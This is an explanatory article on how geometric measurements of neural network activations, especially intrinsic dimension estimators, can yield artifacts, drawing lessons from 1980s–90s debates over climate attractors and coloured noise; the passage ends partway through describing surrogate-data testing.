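# Artifacts in geometric measurements of neural network activations

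## What geometric measurements of activations compute

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called the layer's activations or its representation of the input. Interpretability researchers often treat this list as a position in space. A layer that produces 4,096 numbers places each input at a point in a space with 4,096 coordinates, and a set of inputs forms a cloud of points. Geometric measurements summarize such clouds by computing, for example, how many dimensions a cloud has, how closely it resembles a cloud from another model, or the angle between the directions for two concepts. Researchers have used the results as evidence about how networks learn, whether a machine wrote a text, and whether a model's answer is true. The results also depend on which inputs were used, how many there were, how much noise they contained, and which formula was applied. An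 artifact is an effect of these factors that is mistaken for a property of the network.

### Activations as a cloud of points

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) used a typical set-up in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. They cut Wikipedia passages off at a chosen word, ran the language model Qwen3-8B on the shortened text, and kept the activations at the final word from every layer. Each passage gives one point per layer, and they used 10,000 passages at a time. The final word is a common choice because this kind of model reads from left to right, so only the last position can carry information about the whole passage.

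The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates, which the architecture fixes. Every layer of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, whatever the input text. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the cloud extends locally, and it can be far lower. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) uses a set of face pictures as a test case. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers. But the pictures differ only in the lighting and in the vertical and horizontal orientation of an artificial head, so the cloud extends in three directions around any one picture.

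Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations partly because many of them believe that real images and texts lie on or near low-dimensional surfaces, and that networks succeed partly by exploiting this. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, trace the interest in measuring networks to that belief, though they doubt that the measurements bear on it. The estimate is also convenient, because it requires no labels and no prior idea of what a layer does, and it yields one number per layer, so layers and models of different sizes can be compared. For example, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one popular estimate peaks at about 19 to 22 in six language models whose layers have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates, which looks like a regularity of language models. Dimension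 is also relevant to safety. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that simple linear classifiers can separate harmful from harmless content in a model's activations, and that dimension affects how easily they can do so.

### Dimension as a rate of growth

Most definitions of dimension are based on how volume grows with radius. If you double the radius of a ball, the length of a line through its centre that fits inside grows by a factor of 2¹, the area of a flat disc by 2², and the volume of a solid region by 2³. The exponent is the dimension. You can therefore find the dimension of a cloud of points by measuring how fast the number of points within a given radius of one of them increases as the radius grows.

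The pointwise dimension makes this exact. Write P(x, r) for the probability that a randomly chosen point falls within distance r of x. Then

d(x) = lim (r → 0) of log P(x, r) / log r.

The limit matters because at any nonzero radius the count also reflects curvature, edges and changes in density. The definition therefore applies to the distribution the points are drawn from, since the points in a finite sample are never arbitrarily close together.

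The correlation dimension applies the same idea to pairs of points. Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia introduced this way of estimating it in 1983, for chaotic systems that experimenters often know only through a single time series, whose neighbouring values are not independent. With N points, the correlation sum is the share of pairs that lie closer together than r:

C(r) = (number of pairs closer than r) / (N(N − 1)/2).

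If C(r), the share of pairs closer than r, shrinks like r^D as r goes to zero, then D is the correlation dimension. In practice, one estimates D by plotting log C(r) against log r and measuring the slope at small r. For example, if 0.1 percent of pairs lie closer than one unit and 0.8 percent lie closer than two, doubling the radius multiplies the share by eight, or 2³, so the slope is 3.

The estimated dimension then depends on where one measures the slope. At very small r there are hardly any pairs to count, and at large r the curve bends because the cloud ends. Grassberger (2007), in *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, calls the extrapolation to zero an inherently ill-posed problem. Levina and Bickel had this difficulty with 481 video frames of a rotating hand, for which the log-log curve has two straight stretches. The one at small distances, which they would normally have used, gives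 a dimension of 19.7, which they dismissed as unreasonable. The other gives 3.9, which they preferred because they knew what the video showed, since nothing in the curve itself marks it as the better answer.

### The ratio of two distances

Estimators based on nearest neighbours avoid fitting a slope. The simplest, TwoNN, uses two distances per point. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) derived it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*.

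Pick a point and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Assume that the cloud has d dimensions there and constant density out to r₂. The ball that reaches the first neighbour has a volume proportional to r₁^d. The shell between the two neighbours has a volume proportional to r₂^d − r₁^d. With constant density, these two volumes behave like independent draws from the same exponential distribution, and for two such draws the share of the first in the total is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. That share is (r₁/r₂)^d. Write μ for the ratio r₂/r₁, and it follows that

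P(μ > t) = t^(−d) for every t ≥ 1.

The density has cancelled, which is the attraction of the method: a crowded region and a sparse one give the same distribution of ratios. Taking logarithms, log μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so

d = 1 / (mean of log μ).

Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of taking the mean directly, and they left out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can badly distort the fit. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with the outliers and 22.16 without them. The method was more accurate on data without heavy tails, giving 13.91 for a uniform cube of dimension 14 and 2.01 for the "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space.

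A mean log ratio of 0.10 between the distances to the second and first neighbours gives a dimension of 10, and the second neighbour is then typically 10.5 percent farther away than the first. If the mean log ratio is 0.05, the dimension is 20 and the second neighbour is typically 5.1 percent farther away. A change of about five percent in one distance relative to the other therefore doubles the estimate. The estimate is even more sensitive at higher dimensions, since a dimension of 100 corresponds to a mean log ratio of 0.01. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives the expected ratio as d/(d − 1), which approaches 1 as d grows.

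Errors that shift all the ratios together are a bigger concern here than random error. With 10,000 independent ratios, the standard error is about one percent, so an estimate of 20 has an uncertainty of about 0.2. But suppose that noise in many extra directions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and that this amount is 1.1 times the squared distance to the nearest neighbour. A ratio of 1.105 then shrinks to 1.051. The estimate rises from 10 to 20 with the same one percent standard error, even though the structure underneath the noise has not changed.

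### More neighbours

The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel, usually just called the MLE, came before TwoNN and uses k neighbours in place of two. Write r(j) for the distance from x to its j-th neighbour. The estimate at x is

d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) × sum over j = 1, …, k − 1 of log( r(k)/r(j) ) ]^(−1).

For k = 2 the sum has a single term, log(r₂/r₁), and the formula reduces to TwoNN at one point. Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates over all points and over k from 10 to 20. Later users mostly average the log ratios first and invert once at the end, a correction David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2005. If half the points have a mean log ratio of 0.10 and the other half 0.05, averaging the dimensions gives 15, while inverting the average log ratio gives 13.3. In interpretability, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the corrected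 form with k = 20 to activations from a model solving school mathematics problems.

Gride, short for generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, keeps to one ratio per point but lets the two neighbours lie farther out. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, worked out the density of the ratio μ = r(n₂)/r(n₁) for any pair of neighbours n₁ < n₂:

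f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [ μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) × B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) ],

where B is the Beta function. Setting n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 recovers TwoNN. For other pairs there is in general no closed formula for d, but the likelihood has a single peak and a computer finds it quickly. The usual convention is n₂ = 2n₁, and Osman and colleagues, for instance, take n₂ from 16 up to 512.

*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) explains that measuring over larger distances is meant to get past the noise. Denti and colleagues demonstrated this on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space. They took the true dimension to be 1, because a single parameter generates the spiral, and added random noise to all three coordinates.

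| Neighbours compared | Estimated dimension | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 2.991 | 2.910 to 3.075 |
| 2nd and 4th | 3.014 | 2.953 to 3.074 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.699 | 2.688 to 2.710 |
| 250th and 500th | 1.560 | 1.557 to 1.562 |
| 750th and 1,500th | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

The distance to these neighbours is the neighbourhood scale of the estimate, and here the result depends heavily on it. None of the narrow intervals overlaps with the estimate from a clearly different scale. A larger scale also makes it harder to meet the derivation's condition that density is constant out to the farther neighbour. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) notes that TwoNN is more likely to meet this condition because it uses such close neighbours. In the last row of the table, the neighbourhood includes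 almost a third of all the points.

When the true value is unknown, Facco and colleagues recommend choosing the scale by looking for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate hardly changes. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) follows this advice and picks a separate Gride scale for each model. The advice is good where a plateau exists, but the five values for the spiral fall steadily from 3 to 1 as the scale grows. Someone who had only these values would have no particular reason to choose the scale that gives 0.997.

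### Straight directions and curved shapes

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers also use a quite different measure, which ignores neighbours altogether. The covariance matrix of a cloud has a set of eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, each of which is the variance of the cloud along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

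Take three eigenvalues. If they are 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If they are 1, 1 and 0, it is 4/2 = 2. If they are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18, which is also 2, although the cloud now extends in three directions. The participation ratio is a soft count, in which a direction with little variance adds little. Chun and colleagues give this as the reason for its popularity: a tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank of the matrix by a full unit and barely moves the participation ratio. (They also show that the ratio itself depends on how many inputs and neurons go into it.)

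A nearest-neighbour estimate does not discount weak directions in this way. Levina and Bickel stretched a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud by raising the correlation between its coordinates. At a correlation of 0.5, the cloud has one eigenvalue of 3 and four of 0.5, so its participation ratio is 2.5. Their estimator stayed near 5 until the correlation was very close to 1. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) compares TwoNN with a relative of the participation ratio that uses singular values in place of eigenvalues. On a single cloud of 1,000 points in the plane, TwoNN gave 1.942 and the relative of the participation ratio gave 1.514. Hadfield interprets TwoNN as describing the cloud locally and the other measure as describing it globally.

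For curved shapes, the participation ratio can instead exceed the local dimension. A circle has local dimension 1, since a single angle fixes the position of a point on it, but its participation ratio is 2 because it spreads equally in two perpendicular directions. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) notes that a warped ring can take up three or more linear dimensions while a single angle still describes it. A loop's participation ratio has no upper limit. If a loop's coordinates are the sines and cosines of θ, 2θ, 3θ, up to 50θ, it still has one parameter, but its participation ratio is 100.

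*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) gives a curved sheet as an example of a shape with two intrinsic dimensions and three linear ones. The participation ratio of such a sheet also depends on its proportions. A sheet rolled into a tube has a local dimension of 2 whatever its length, but its participation ratio is close to 1 if the tube is very long, because nearly all the variance lies along the tube's axis. The ratio is close to 2 if the tube is very short, and it is 3 at the length where the variances in all three directions are equal.

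Even specialists can confuse linear dimension with local dimension. Levina and Bickel defended an estimate of about 3 for the rotating hand by arguing that it takes several basic pictures (front, back and profile) to represent all the poses, which is an argument about linear dimension. The hand turned along a one-dimensional path, and a smooth one-parameter family of pictures has local dimension 1 however many basic pictures it takes to reconstruct them. The excess over 1 must have another source, perhaps noise in the video or the spacing of the frames.

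*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) states that, in language models, manifold dimension, covariance rank and effective rank quantify different properties and need not agree. They also respond differently to a change of coordinates. Multiplying one coordinate of a layer by a thousand and dividing the next layer's weights on that coordinate by a thousand leaves the network's function unchanged. It also preserves the limit that defines the local dimension, as any smooth invertible transformation does. But the participation ratio falls to nearly 1, and the nearest neighbours of most points change.

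### Limit, scale and sample

Suppose a researcher reports a dimension of 20 for the middle layer of a language model. The researcher could have been asking any of three questions, which have different answers.

For a language model, the dimension measured at radius r tends to 0 as r shrinks to zero. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a model's vocabulary is finite, so its input layer contains only finitely many possible points, and that the later layers can map finite texts to at most a countable set of points. Such sets have dimension zero. This argument is correct, though it does not carry over to images. The result cannot help compare layers, because every layer gets the same value.

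People usually want to know what the cloud looks like at a finite scale. Facco and colleagues give the example of a large molecule in motion. In the limit of small scales, its configurations extend in three directions for every atom, but most of these motions are tiny, and chemists care about the few in which the molecule moves a long way. Just as a garden hose looks like a line from across the street and a tube from up close, the cloud can look different at different scales, so any description of it must include the scale.

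The value a dimension estimator returns depends on the number of points in the sample. Levina and Bickel observed that 100 highly correlated points look like a line, whereas 2,000 points from the same distribution fill out the space around the line. The estimator and the number of neighbours stayed the same, but with more points the neighbours were closer, so the estimator measured a smaller scale. Facco and colleagues saw the same effect in a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate settled at 2 at around 1,000 points, then climbed as they added more.

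The spiral shows how much the answers can differ. Noise in all three coordinates spreads the distribution through three-dimensional space, so the limit is 3. At scales well above the noise, the shape is a curve and the dimension is 1. TwoNN returned 2.99, which is within 0.01 of the limit. Denti and colleagues count this as a bias of about 2, which is fair because they wanted the dimension of the curve. Whether an estimator has failed depends on the estimand, the quantity it is supposed to recover, which studies of neural networks often leave unstated.

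Artifacts arise in two ways. A researcher may mistake the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another, for instance by reading a TwoNN estimate of 20 on a particular sample as the number of variables that a layer uses. Or the researcher may understand the question but attribute to the network something that the sample produced. For example, if one model's dimension is estimated from 100 points and another's from 2,000, the difference between the estimates may come entirely from the number of points.

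The second mistake is easy to make even when the point counts match. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, a study of mathematical reasoning, takes its points from 50 problems, with at most 30 generated words or word pieces for each. One answer can therefore supply more points than the 20 neighbours in the formula. If the points from one answer lie close together, the estimate mostly reflects how activations drift while the model writes a single answer. The estimate then depends on the length of the answers and how they were sampled, so a lower value in the middle layers would not by itself show that the model reasons there in a more compact space.

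Repeating a measurement does not expose either kind of artifact. For example, TwoNN would estimate a dimension near 3 every time fresh noise was added to the same 5,000 points on the spiral.

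## The climate attractor claim and the limits of short records

In the 1980s, physicists and climate scientists debated whether as few as four variables could govern the ice ages. The evidence that they could was a correlation dimension of about 3, estimated from one core of deep-sea sediment. The debate led to explicit limits on the dimension one can estimate from a given number of points, and these limits apply to a set of neural network activations as well as to a climate record.

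### From one series to a cloud of points

The state of a system is a point in a space with one coordinate for each variable, and the point moves as the system changes. If the system loses energy, the point eventually settles into a small part of the space, called the attractor. A pendulum with friction comes to rest, so its attractor is a single point, with dimension 0. A pendulum clock keeps repeating one cycle, so its attractor is a closed loop, with dimension 1. A chaotic system never returns exactly to an earlier state, and states that start almost equal soon drift far apart. Its attractor typically has a fractional dimension. *On the quest for chaotic attractors in hydrological processes* (Koutsoyiannis, 2006) explains that the dimension, rounded up to a whole number, gives the number of variables needed to describe the state.

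Nobody can measure every variable of the climate. Researchers get around this with delay vectors, which use several values of one measured series y as if they were separate coordinates:

x(t) = ( y(t), y(t + τ), …, y(t + (m − 1)τ) ).

Here τ is a fixed delay and m is the number of coordinates. With m = 3 and a delay of one step, the series 5, 7, 8, 6, 3 gives the points (5, 7, 8), (7, 8, 6) and (8, 6, 3). The later values make up for the unmeasured variables. For example, you can't tell which way a pendulum is swinging from one position, but you can from two in quick succession. With one coordinate the clock's pendulum moves back and forth along a line, and with two it traces the loop. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that delay vectors generally trace a smoothly deformed copy of the attractor, with the same dimension, if m is more than twice that dimension. The theorem assumes data without noise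 and does not specify how many points are needed.

The method had worked in the laboratory. West (1988), in *Strange Attractors in Geophysical Flow Fields*, describes experiments on an oscillating chemical reaction involving at least 25 substances. The experimenters monitored only one, bromide, and three delay coordinates were enough to capture the dynamics. It was also reasonable to hope that a very large system might be described by only a few variables. Theiler (1988), in *Quantifying Chaos*, gives the example of a fluid, which has about 10²³ microscopic degrees of freedom but needs only a few variables when it flows smoothly.

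### A dimension of 3.1 for the ice ages

Nicolis and Nicolis (1984), in *Is there a climatic attractor?*, applied the method to a sediment core from the equatorial Pacific. The core's mix of oxygen isotopes indicates how much ice there was on Earth over about a million years. They estimated the dimension using one coordinate, then two, then three, and watched for the estimate to stop rising. They reasoned that pure noise fills any space, so its estimated dimension keeps rising as coordinates are added, whereas the estimate for a deterministic system levels off at the dimension of its attractor.

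The estimate levelled off at about 3.1 with four coordinates. Nicolis and Nicolis later concluded in *Nonlinear dynamic systems in the geosciences* that climate on this time scale behaves as deterministic chaos, that modelling it requires at least four variables, and that it can be predicted roughly 30,000 years ahead. If they were right, a model with a few equations could in principle reproduce the ice ages.

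However, the core supplied only 184 measurements. West reports that Nicolis and Nicolis interpolated between them to get 500 values. This reduced the spacing between values from about 5,400 years to 2,000 years but added no information about the climate.

Peter Grassberger, who co-invented the method, repeated the analysis in *Do climatic attractors exist?* (1986). He found no sign of a low-dimensional attractor in the global climate of the past one to two million years, averaged over 5,000-year periods, or in 7,000 years of yearly averages for a local climate. He attributed the earlier estimate of 3.1 to smoothing from interpolation. He also compared the record with random series that fluctuated in a similar way, an early use of surrogate data.

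Interpolation could lower the estimate. The added values lie on a smooth curve between two measurements, so the added delay vectors lie on a smooth curve between two points of the cloud. Many of the closest pairs then consist of two points on the same curve, and the number of such pairs within distance r grows in proportion to r, as it does on any line. At small distances this pulls the slope toward 1, regardless of the climate's dynamics.

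Nicolis and Nicolis defended their result in *Nature* in 1987, and Grassberger replied in the same issue. They repeated the dimension of 3.1 and the four variables in a 1991 account that does not cite Grassberger's reanalysis. In it, they fairly point out that an estimate that fails to level off can mean either that the series is random or that its dimension is too high for the available data to reveal. Grassberger's negative result therefore does not rule out a high-dimensional attractor. But the interpolated record was the only evidence for the interesting claim, that the dimension is low.

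### The Eckmann-Ruelle bound

In 1992, Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle showed that the number of points alone limits the dimension one can find. The argument takes only a few lines. N points form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or about N²/2. The correlation sum C(r) is a share of those pairs, so it can never exceed 1. If it is not zero, it must include at least one pair, so it cannot be smaller than 2/N². Now suppose that the log-log plot has slope D over one decade of distance, from r to 10r. Then

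C(10r) = 10^D × C(r).

The left side is at most 1 and C(r) is at least 2/N², which gives

10^D ≤ N²/2, or D ≤ 2 log₁₀ N − 0.3.

Eckmann and Ruelle dropped the 0.3 and gave the limit as 2 log₁₀ N. The limit does not depend on what the N points represent. It is 4.5 for the 184 measurements from the core and 5.4 for the 500 interpolated values, so interpolation raises it by almost one dimension.

The ceiling undermines the test that Nicolis and Nicolis used. An endless series of independent random numbers would give a dimension equal to m for every m. With only 184 of them, an estimate read over a decade has to stop rising by 4.5 at the latest. A levelling-off is therefore something that random data produce too, and an estimate close to the ceiling is no evidence of an attractor. West acknowledges that a finite random series need not keep pace with m, but he still thought that later studies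 with more data had escaped Grassberger's criticism. Three of the estimates he discusses can be set against their ceilings:

| Record | Values used | Estimated dimension | 2 log₁₀ N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotopes in the deep-sea core, a million years | 500, from 184 measurements | 3.1 | 5.4 (4.5 for 184) |
| Daily heights of a pressure level in the atmosphere, about 40 years | 108,756 | 6 | 10.1 |
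| Vertical wind speed, 11 hours | 3,960 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

Anastasios Tsonis and James Elsner's estimate of 7.3 for the wind is slightly above its ceiling, so they cannot have measured the slope over a full tenfold range of distances. West nevertheless concluded that the wind has an attractor, and he took the fractional part of 7.3 as a sign of chaos. But a fitted slope is almost never a whole number, even when the true dimension is.

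The other two estimates are below their ceilings, which means only that the bound does not rule them out. The 184 measurements form 16,836 pairs. If the share of pairs closer than r shrinks as r^3.1 from the largest distance downward, only about 13 pairs are within a tenth of that distance. The 500 interpolated values would give about 99 such pairs and a much more convincing plot, although interpolation adds no measurements.

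Isliker (1992), in *A scaling test for correlation dimensions*, found that the most important measure of a record's length is the number of cycles it contains, rather than the number of points. The ice ages come roughly every 100,000 years, so the core contains about ten cycles. Interpolating the record to a million values would not add any more.

The bound also applies to activations. With 10,000 points, a common sample size for language models, a slope measured over one decade of distance cannot exceed 8. Measuring a slope of 20 this way would take about ten billion points. Estimates near 20 are still common in language models because nearest-neighbour estimators such as TwoNN do not need a decade of distance, so this limit does not apply to them. But the shortage of small distances does affect them. If 10,000 points followed an exact power law with exponent 20, the farthest pair would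 be only about 2.4 times as far apart as the closest pair. The nearest neighbours would be almost as far away as all the other points, and the estimate would describe the cloud at close to its full size.

### How much data is enough

The Eckmann-Ruelle bound is generous, because it lets the straight part of the plot run all the way up to the largest distance in the cloud. In reality the plot bends well before that. Take points spread evenly over a cube of dimension D with sides of length 1, and let the distance between two points be their largest difference in any coordinate. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by less than r with probability 2r − r², where the r² comes from the ends of the interval. All D coordinates must pass, so

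C(r) = (2r − r²)^D,

and the slope of the log-log plot at r is D(2 − 2r)/(2 − r). At r = 0.5 this is only two-thirds of the true dimension. To get within 5 percent of D, one has to stay below r = 0.095.

Smith (1988), in *Intrinsic limits on dimension calculations*, combined this edge effect with the gaps between neighbouring points. For the plot to be straight over even a factor of four in distance, much less than a factor of ten, it must be straight from 0.095 down to 0.024, or about 1/42. If a typical point must also have a neighbour at that distance, you need about 42^D points, where D is the dimension. That is 74,088 points for a dimension of 3 and 5.5 billion for a dimension of 6.

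This requirement is too strict for the correlation sum, which needs some close pairs but not a close neighbour for every point. With 1,000 points in the three-dimensional cube, about 50 pairs lie within 1/42 of each other, which is enough for a rough slope. M. A. H. Nerenberg and Christopher Essex argued in 1990 that Smith had overstated the requirement, and others often quote their alternative as 10^(2 + 0.4D). They had an interest in the outcome because they were two of the three scientists behind the estimate of 6 from 108,756 atmospheric values. Smith's rule would require about 50,000 times as many values for that estimate, while their own rule requires only 25,000 in total.

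*An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations* (Hong and Hong, 1994) revised both Smith's result and that of Eckmann and Ruelle. Its minimum for the number of data points, N, is √2 × (√27.5)^D. Squaring this gives N²/2 > 27.5^D, which is a condition on the number of pairs of points, since N points form about N²/2 pairs.

| Rule | Points for dimension 3 | Points for dimension 6 |
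|---|---|---|
| Eckmann and Ruelle, 10^(D/2) | 32 | 1,000 |
| Hong and Hong | 204 | 29,400 |
| Nerenberg and Essex | 1,585 | 25,100 |
| Smith | 74,088 | 5.5 billion |

For a dimension of 3, the strictest rule requires more than two thousand times as many points as the most lenient. The core's 184 measurements satisfy only the most lenient rule, which was never meant as a sufficient condition. The 500 interpolated values would also satisfy Hong and Hong's rule, which is a good reason to apply such rules to the number of measurements rather than the number of points entered into the program.

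No rule of this kind can be exact, because real attractors are not cubes. Albano, Mees and colleagues, in *Data Requirements for Reliable Estimation of Correlation Dimensions*, point out that the amount of data needed depends on the shape of the attractor, how the points are distributed over it and the precision of the data. If the chaotic part of the motion is small enough compared with the rest, and the system seldom visits the regions with fine structure, every method will fail. A sample large enough for a simple attractor can be too small for a complicated one, and the researcher usually does not know in advance which kind it is.

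Researchers had the same dispute over rainfall and river flow. Koutsoyiannis describes two decades of studies that reported attractors with dimensions from about 0.5 to 10. He treated the dimension as a statistical quantity that requires a certain sample size to estimate, and concluded that even the longest hydrological records are far too short for an accurate estimate. He found no sign of low-dimensional chaos in his own analyses of humidity, rainfall and runoff.

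Good forecasts do not show that a system is chaotic, even though a model built on a real attractor ought to forecast well. Koutsoyiannis reports that a forecasting method from chaos theory did well on the historical monthly flows of the Nile, but it did equally well on artificial flows from a random model. Good forecasts can still be useful for other reasons.

### One variable of a large system

More data would not remove every difficulty. Edward Lorenz, whose three-equation model of 1963 had introduced meteorologists to chaos, doubted in a 1991 *Nature* paper that the low dimensions reported for weather describe the whole atmosphere. He suggested that the atmosphere may behave like a set of loosely coupled subsystems, each with a low dimension.

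This is consistent with Takens's theorem, which implies that, in the limit of small distances, almost any single variable carries information about the entire attractor. Ten copies of Lorenz's three-equation model, each with a dimension of about 2, form a system with a dimension of about 20 if each copy influences the others very slightly. If you measure one variable in one copy, the other nine displace its path only by tiny amounts. Detecting them requires pairs of points closer together than those displacements, and a realistic record contains none. At the distances the record does contain, the slope is about 2.

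An estimate of 2 would then be accurate for the one copy and wrong by a factor of ten for the system. Different variables of the same atmosphere could also give different dimensions, depending on their subsystem and how strongly it is coupled to the rest. Published estimates do differ. West reports, for example, that Klaus Fraedrich obtained 3.2 for daily surface pressure in winter and 3.9 in summer, with no clear value for the whole year. Differences in season, time scale and amount of data could also explain the spread, so it does not prove Lorenz right. His suggestion still means that even a reliable low value from a single variable cannot establish how many variables govern the weather.

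## Random signals that look low-dimensional: coloured noise and brain recordings

In 1989, Alfred Osborne and Antonello Provenzale described random signals whose estimated dimension is low, levels off as one adds coordinates, and stays the same however many points one collects. A longer record therefore doesn't help show whether such a signal is chaotic or random, though the climate debate had left open the hope that it would.

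### Noise with a memory

The power spectrum of a signal gives the strength of its fluctuations at each frequency. White noise, such as a series of independent random numbers, is equally strong at all frequencies, while coloured noise is stronger at some than at others. Osborne and Provenzale studied noise whose power falls with the frequency f as 1/f^α, so that slow fluctuations dominate and neighbouring values resemble each other. They made each signal by adding waves of many frequencies, with amplitudes set by the spectrum and a random starting point, or phase, for each wave. A record of 10,000 values contains 5,000 independent random phases, so no small set of variables governs it.

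Even so, the usual method gives these signals a small dimension. Theiler (1991), in *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f^α noise*, states the result as

D = 2/(α − 1) for α between 1 and 3.

An α of 1.5 gives a dimension of 4, and an α of 2.5 gives 1.33. An α of about 1.65 gives 3.1, the same value that Nicolis and Nicolis reported for the ice ages.

When α = 2, the signal is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step. If every coordinate is a separate random walk, the path is typically √T step lengths from its start after T steps. It therefore takes about 25 steps to get 5 step lengths away and about 100 steps to get 10 away. A point on the path has about 50 neighbours within 5 step lengths, 25 before it and 25 after it, and about 200 within 10. Doubling the distance multiplies the count by four, or 2², so the slope is 2.

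This count leaves out later returns to the same place. A random walk in one or two dimensions always returns eventually, but in three or more it may not. So with enough coordinates, almost all of a point's neighbours are the points just before and after it, and adding more coordinates barely changes the slope. A longer record doesn't help either, because a point still has about 200 neighbours within 10 step lengths whether the path has ten thousand points or a million. The share of close pairs falls in proportion to 1/N, which lowers the whole log-log curve without changing its slope.

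By the same reasoning, for other values of α the typical distance after T steps grows as T^H, with H = (α − 1)/2. The path therefore takes about r^(1/H) steps to get a distance r away, so the number of neighbours within r grows with exponent 1/H = 2/(α − 1).

### Roughness and returns

Theiler replied that people use fractal dimension to measure both the number of degrees of freedom of a system and the roughness of a path, which he called its crinkliness. The path of a random walk is so crinkly that it has dimension 2. The estimate is therefore correct for the shape of the path but wrong as a count of the variables that produce it. The path on a chaotic attractor, by contrast, is smooth and has dimension 1. The attractor has a higher dimension because the path keeps returning close to places it has visited.

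He argued that a good algorithm can avoid this error. Half a cycle of Lorenz's attractor is too little to estimate its dimension from, however many points it contains. A record of pure 1/f^α noise is always too short in the same way, because its slowest strong fluctuation lasts about as long as the record itself. Doubling the record's length doesn't fix this, because the longer record includes fluctuations that are twice as slow.

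In real signals, the power stops rising below some frequency, so the signal returns to earlier values. With enough data, the slope then rises to the number of coordinates m, as it should for noise. For noise with α = 2 and a correlation time of τ sampling intervals, Theiler found that the number of points must be much larger than τ^(m/2). If τ is 100, that means much more than 10,000 points for four coordinates and 100 million for eight. Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992), in *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series*, generated 4,000 values of such noise, or about 15 correlation times, a length they considered typical of records from nature. With eight coordinates, the estimated dimension was about 2.5.

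Most laboratory signals pass through a filter that removes fast fluctuations, and in 1993 Paul Rapp and colleagues reported that filtered noise can imitate a low-dimensional attractor. In one example, Theiler removed the fastest fluctuations from 16,384 points of noise with α = 2. The log-log plot had a slope of m at small distances, 1 over a short stretch above that, and 2 at large distances. The slope of 1 appears because the filtered path is locally smooth. Either of the last two slopes could be mistaken for a small dimension.

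Signals other than coloured noise can also look low-dimensional. Provenzale and colleagues added large random jumps to white noise, about one every hundred values. At large distances, the dimension estimate levelled off at 2.7. Astronomers had seen a similar curve for the X-ray source Hercules X-1 and inferred low-dimensional chaos beneath small random fluctuations.

### Leaving out pairs that are close in time

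Theiler had proposed a simple correction in 1986. Since the misleading pairs are close together in time, the correlation sum should leave them out. With a minimum separation of W steps it becomes

C(r) = (number of pairs closer than r and more than W steps apart) / ((N − W)(N − W − 1)/2).

With 10,000 points and W = 100, the correction removes only 2 percent of all pairs. But those pairs can make up nearly all the pairs at small distances, so removing them may change the slope completely.

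W has to be longer than the signal's memory, which people often underestimate. Provenzale and colleagues proposed a plot for choosing W. For each separation in time, it shows the distance within which 1 percent of the pairs lie, then 10 percent, 50 percent and so on. These distances grow at first, as the path moves away from where it was, and level off once the signal has lost its memory. W should be at least as long as the time this takes. For Lorenz's model that time was surprisingly long. For 1/f noise the curves never levelled off, so no W is large enough. An algorithm that required a large enough W would exclude every pair and return no estimate instead of a false one.

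Grassberger recommends an even simpler check, plotting all the close pairs against their separation in time to see whether they pile up at short separations. He lists ignoring this problem among the most common reasons for wrong claims of low-dimensional attractors. He also considers a large fraction of the literature questionable, which he attributes to the algorithm being so easy to program.

The pairs that remain after the correction are still not independent. If a path passes close to a place it visited a thousand steps earlier, neighbouring points on the two passes are also close to each other. A single return in a densely sampled record can therefore produce many close pairs, all more than W steps apart.

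### Surrogate data

A second safeguard asks whether noise with the same spectrum would have given the same answer. The noise for this comparison comes from the data themselves, through a procedure called phase randomization:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the series, which expresses it as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase.
2. Keep every amplitude and replace every phase with a random angle.
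3. Add the waves up again. The result is a surrogate, a new series with the same power spectrum as the original.
4. Repeat this with fresh random angles to get a whole set of surrogates.
5. Estimate the dimension of each surrogate with exactly the settings used for the original, and compare.

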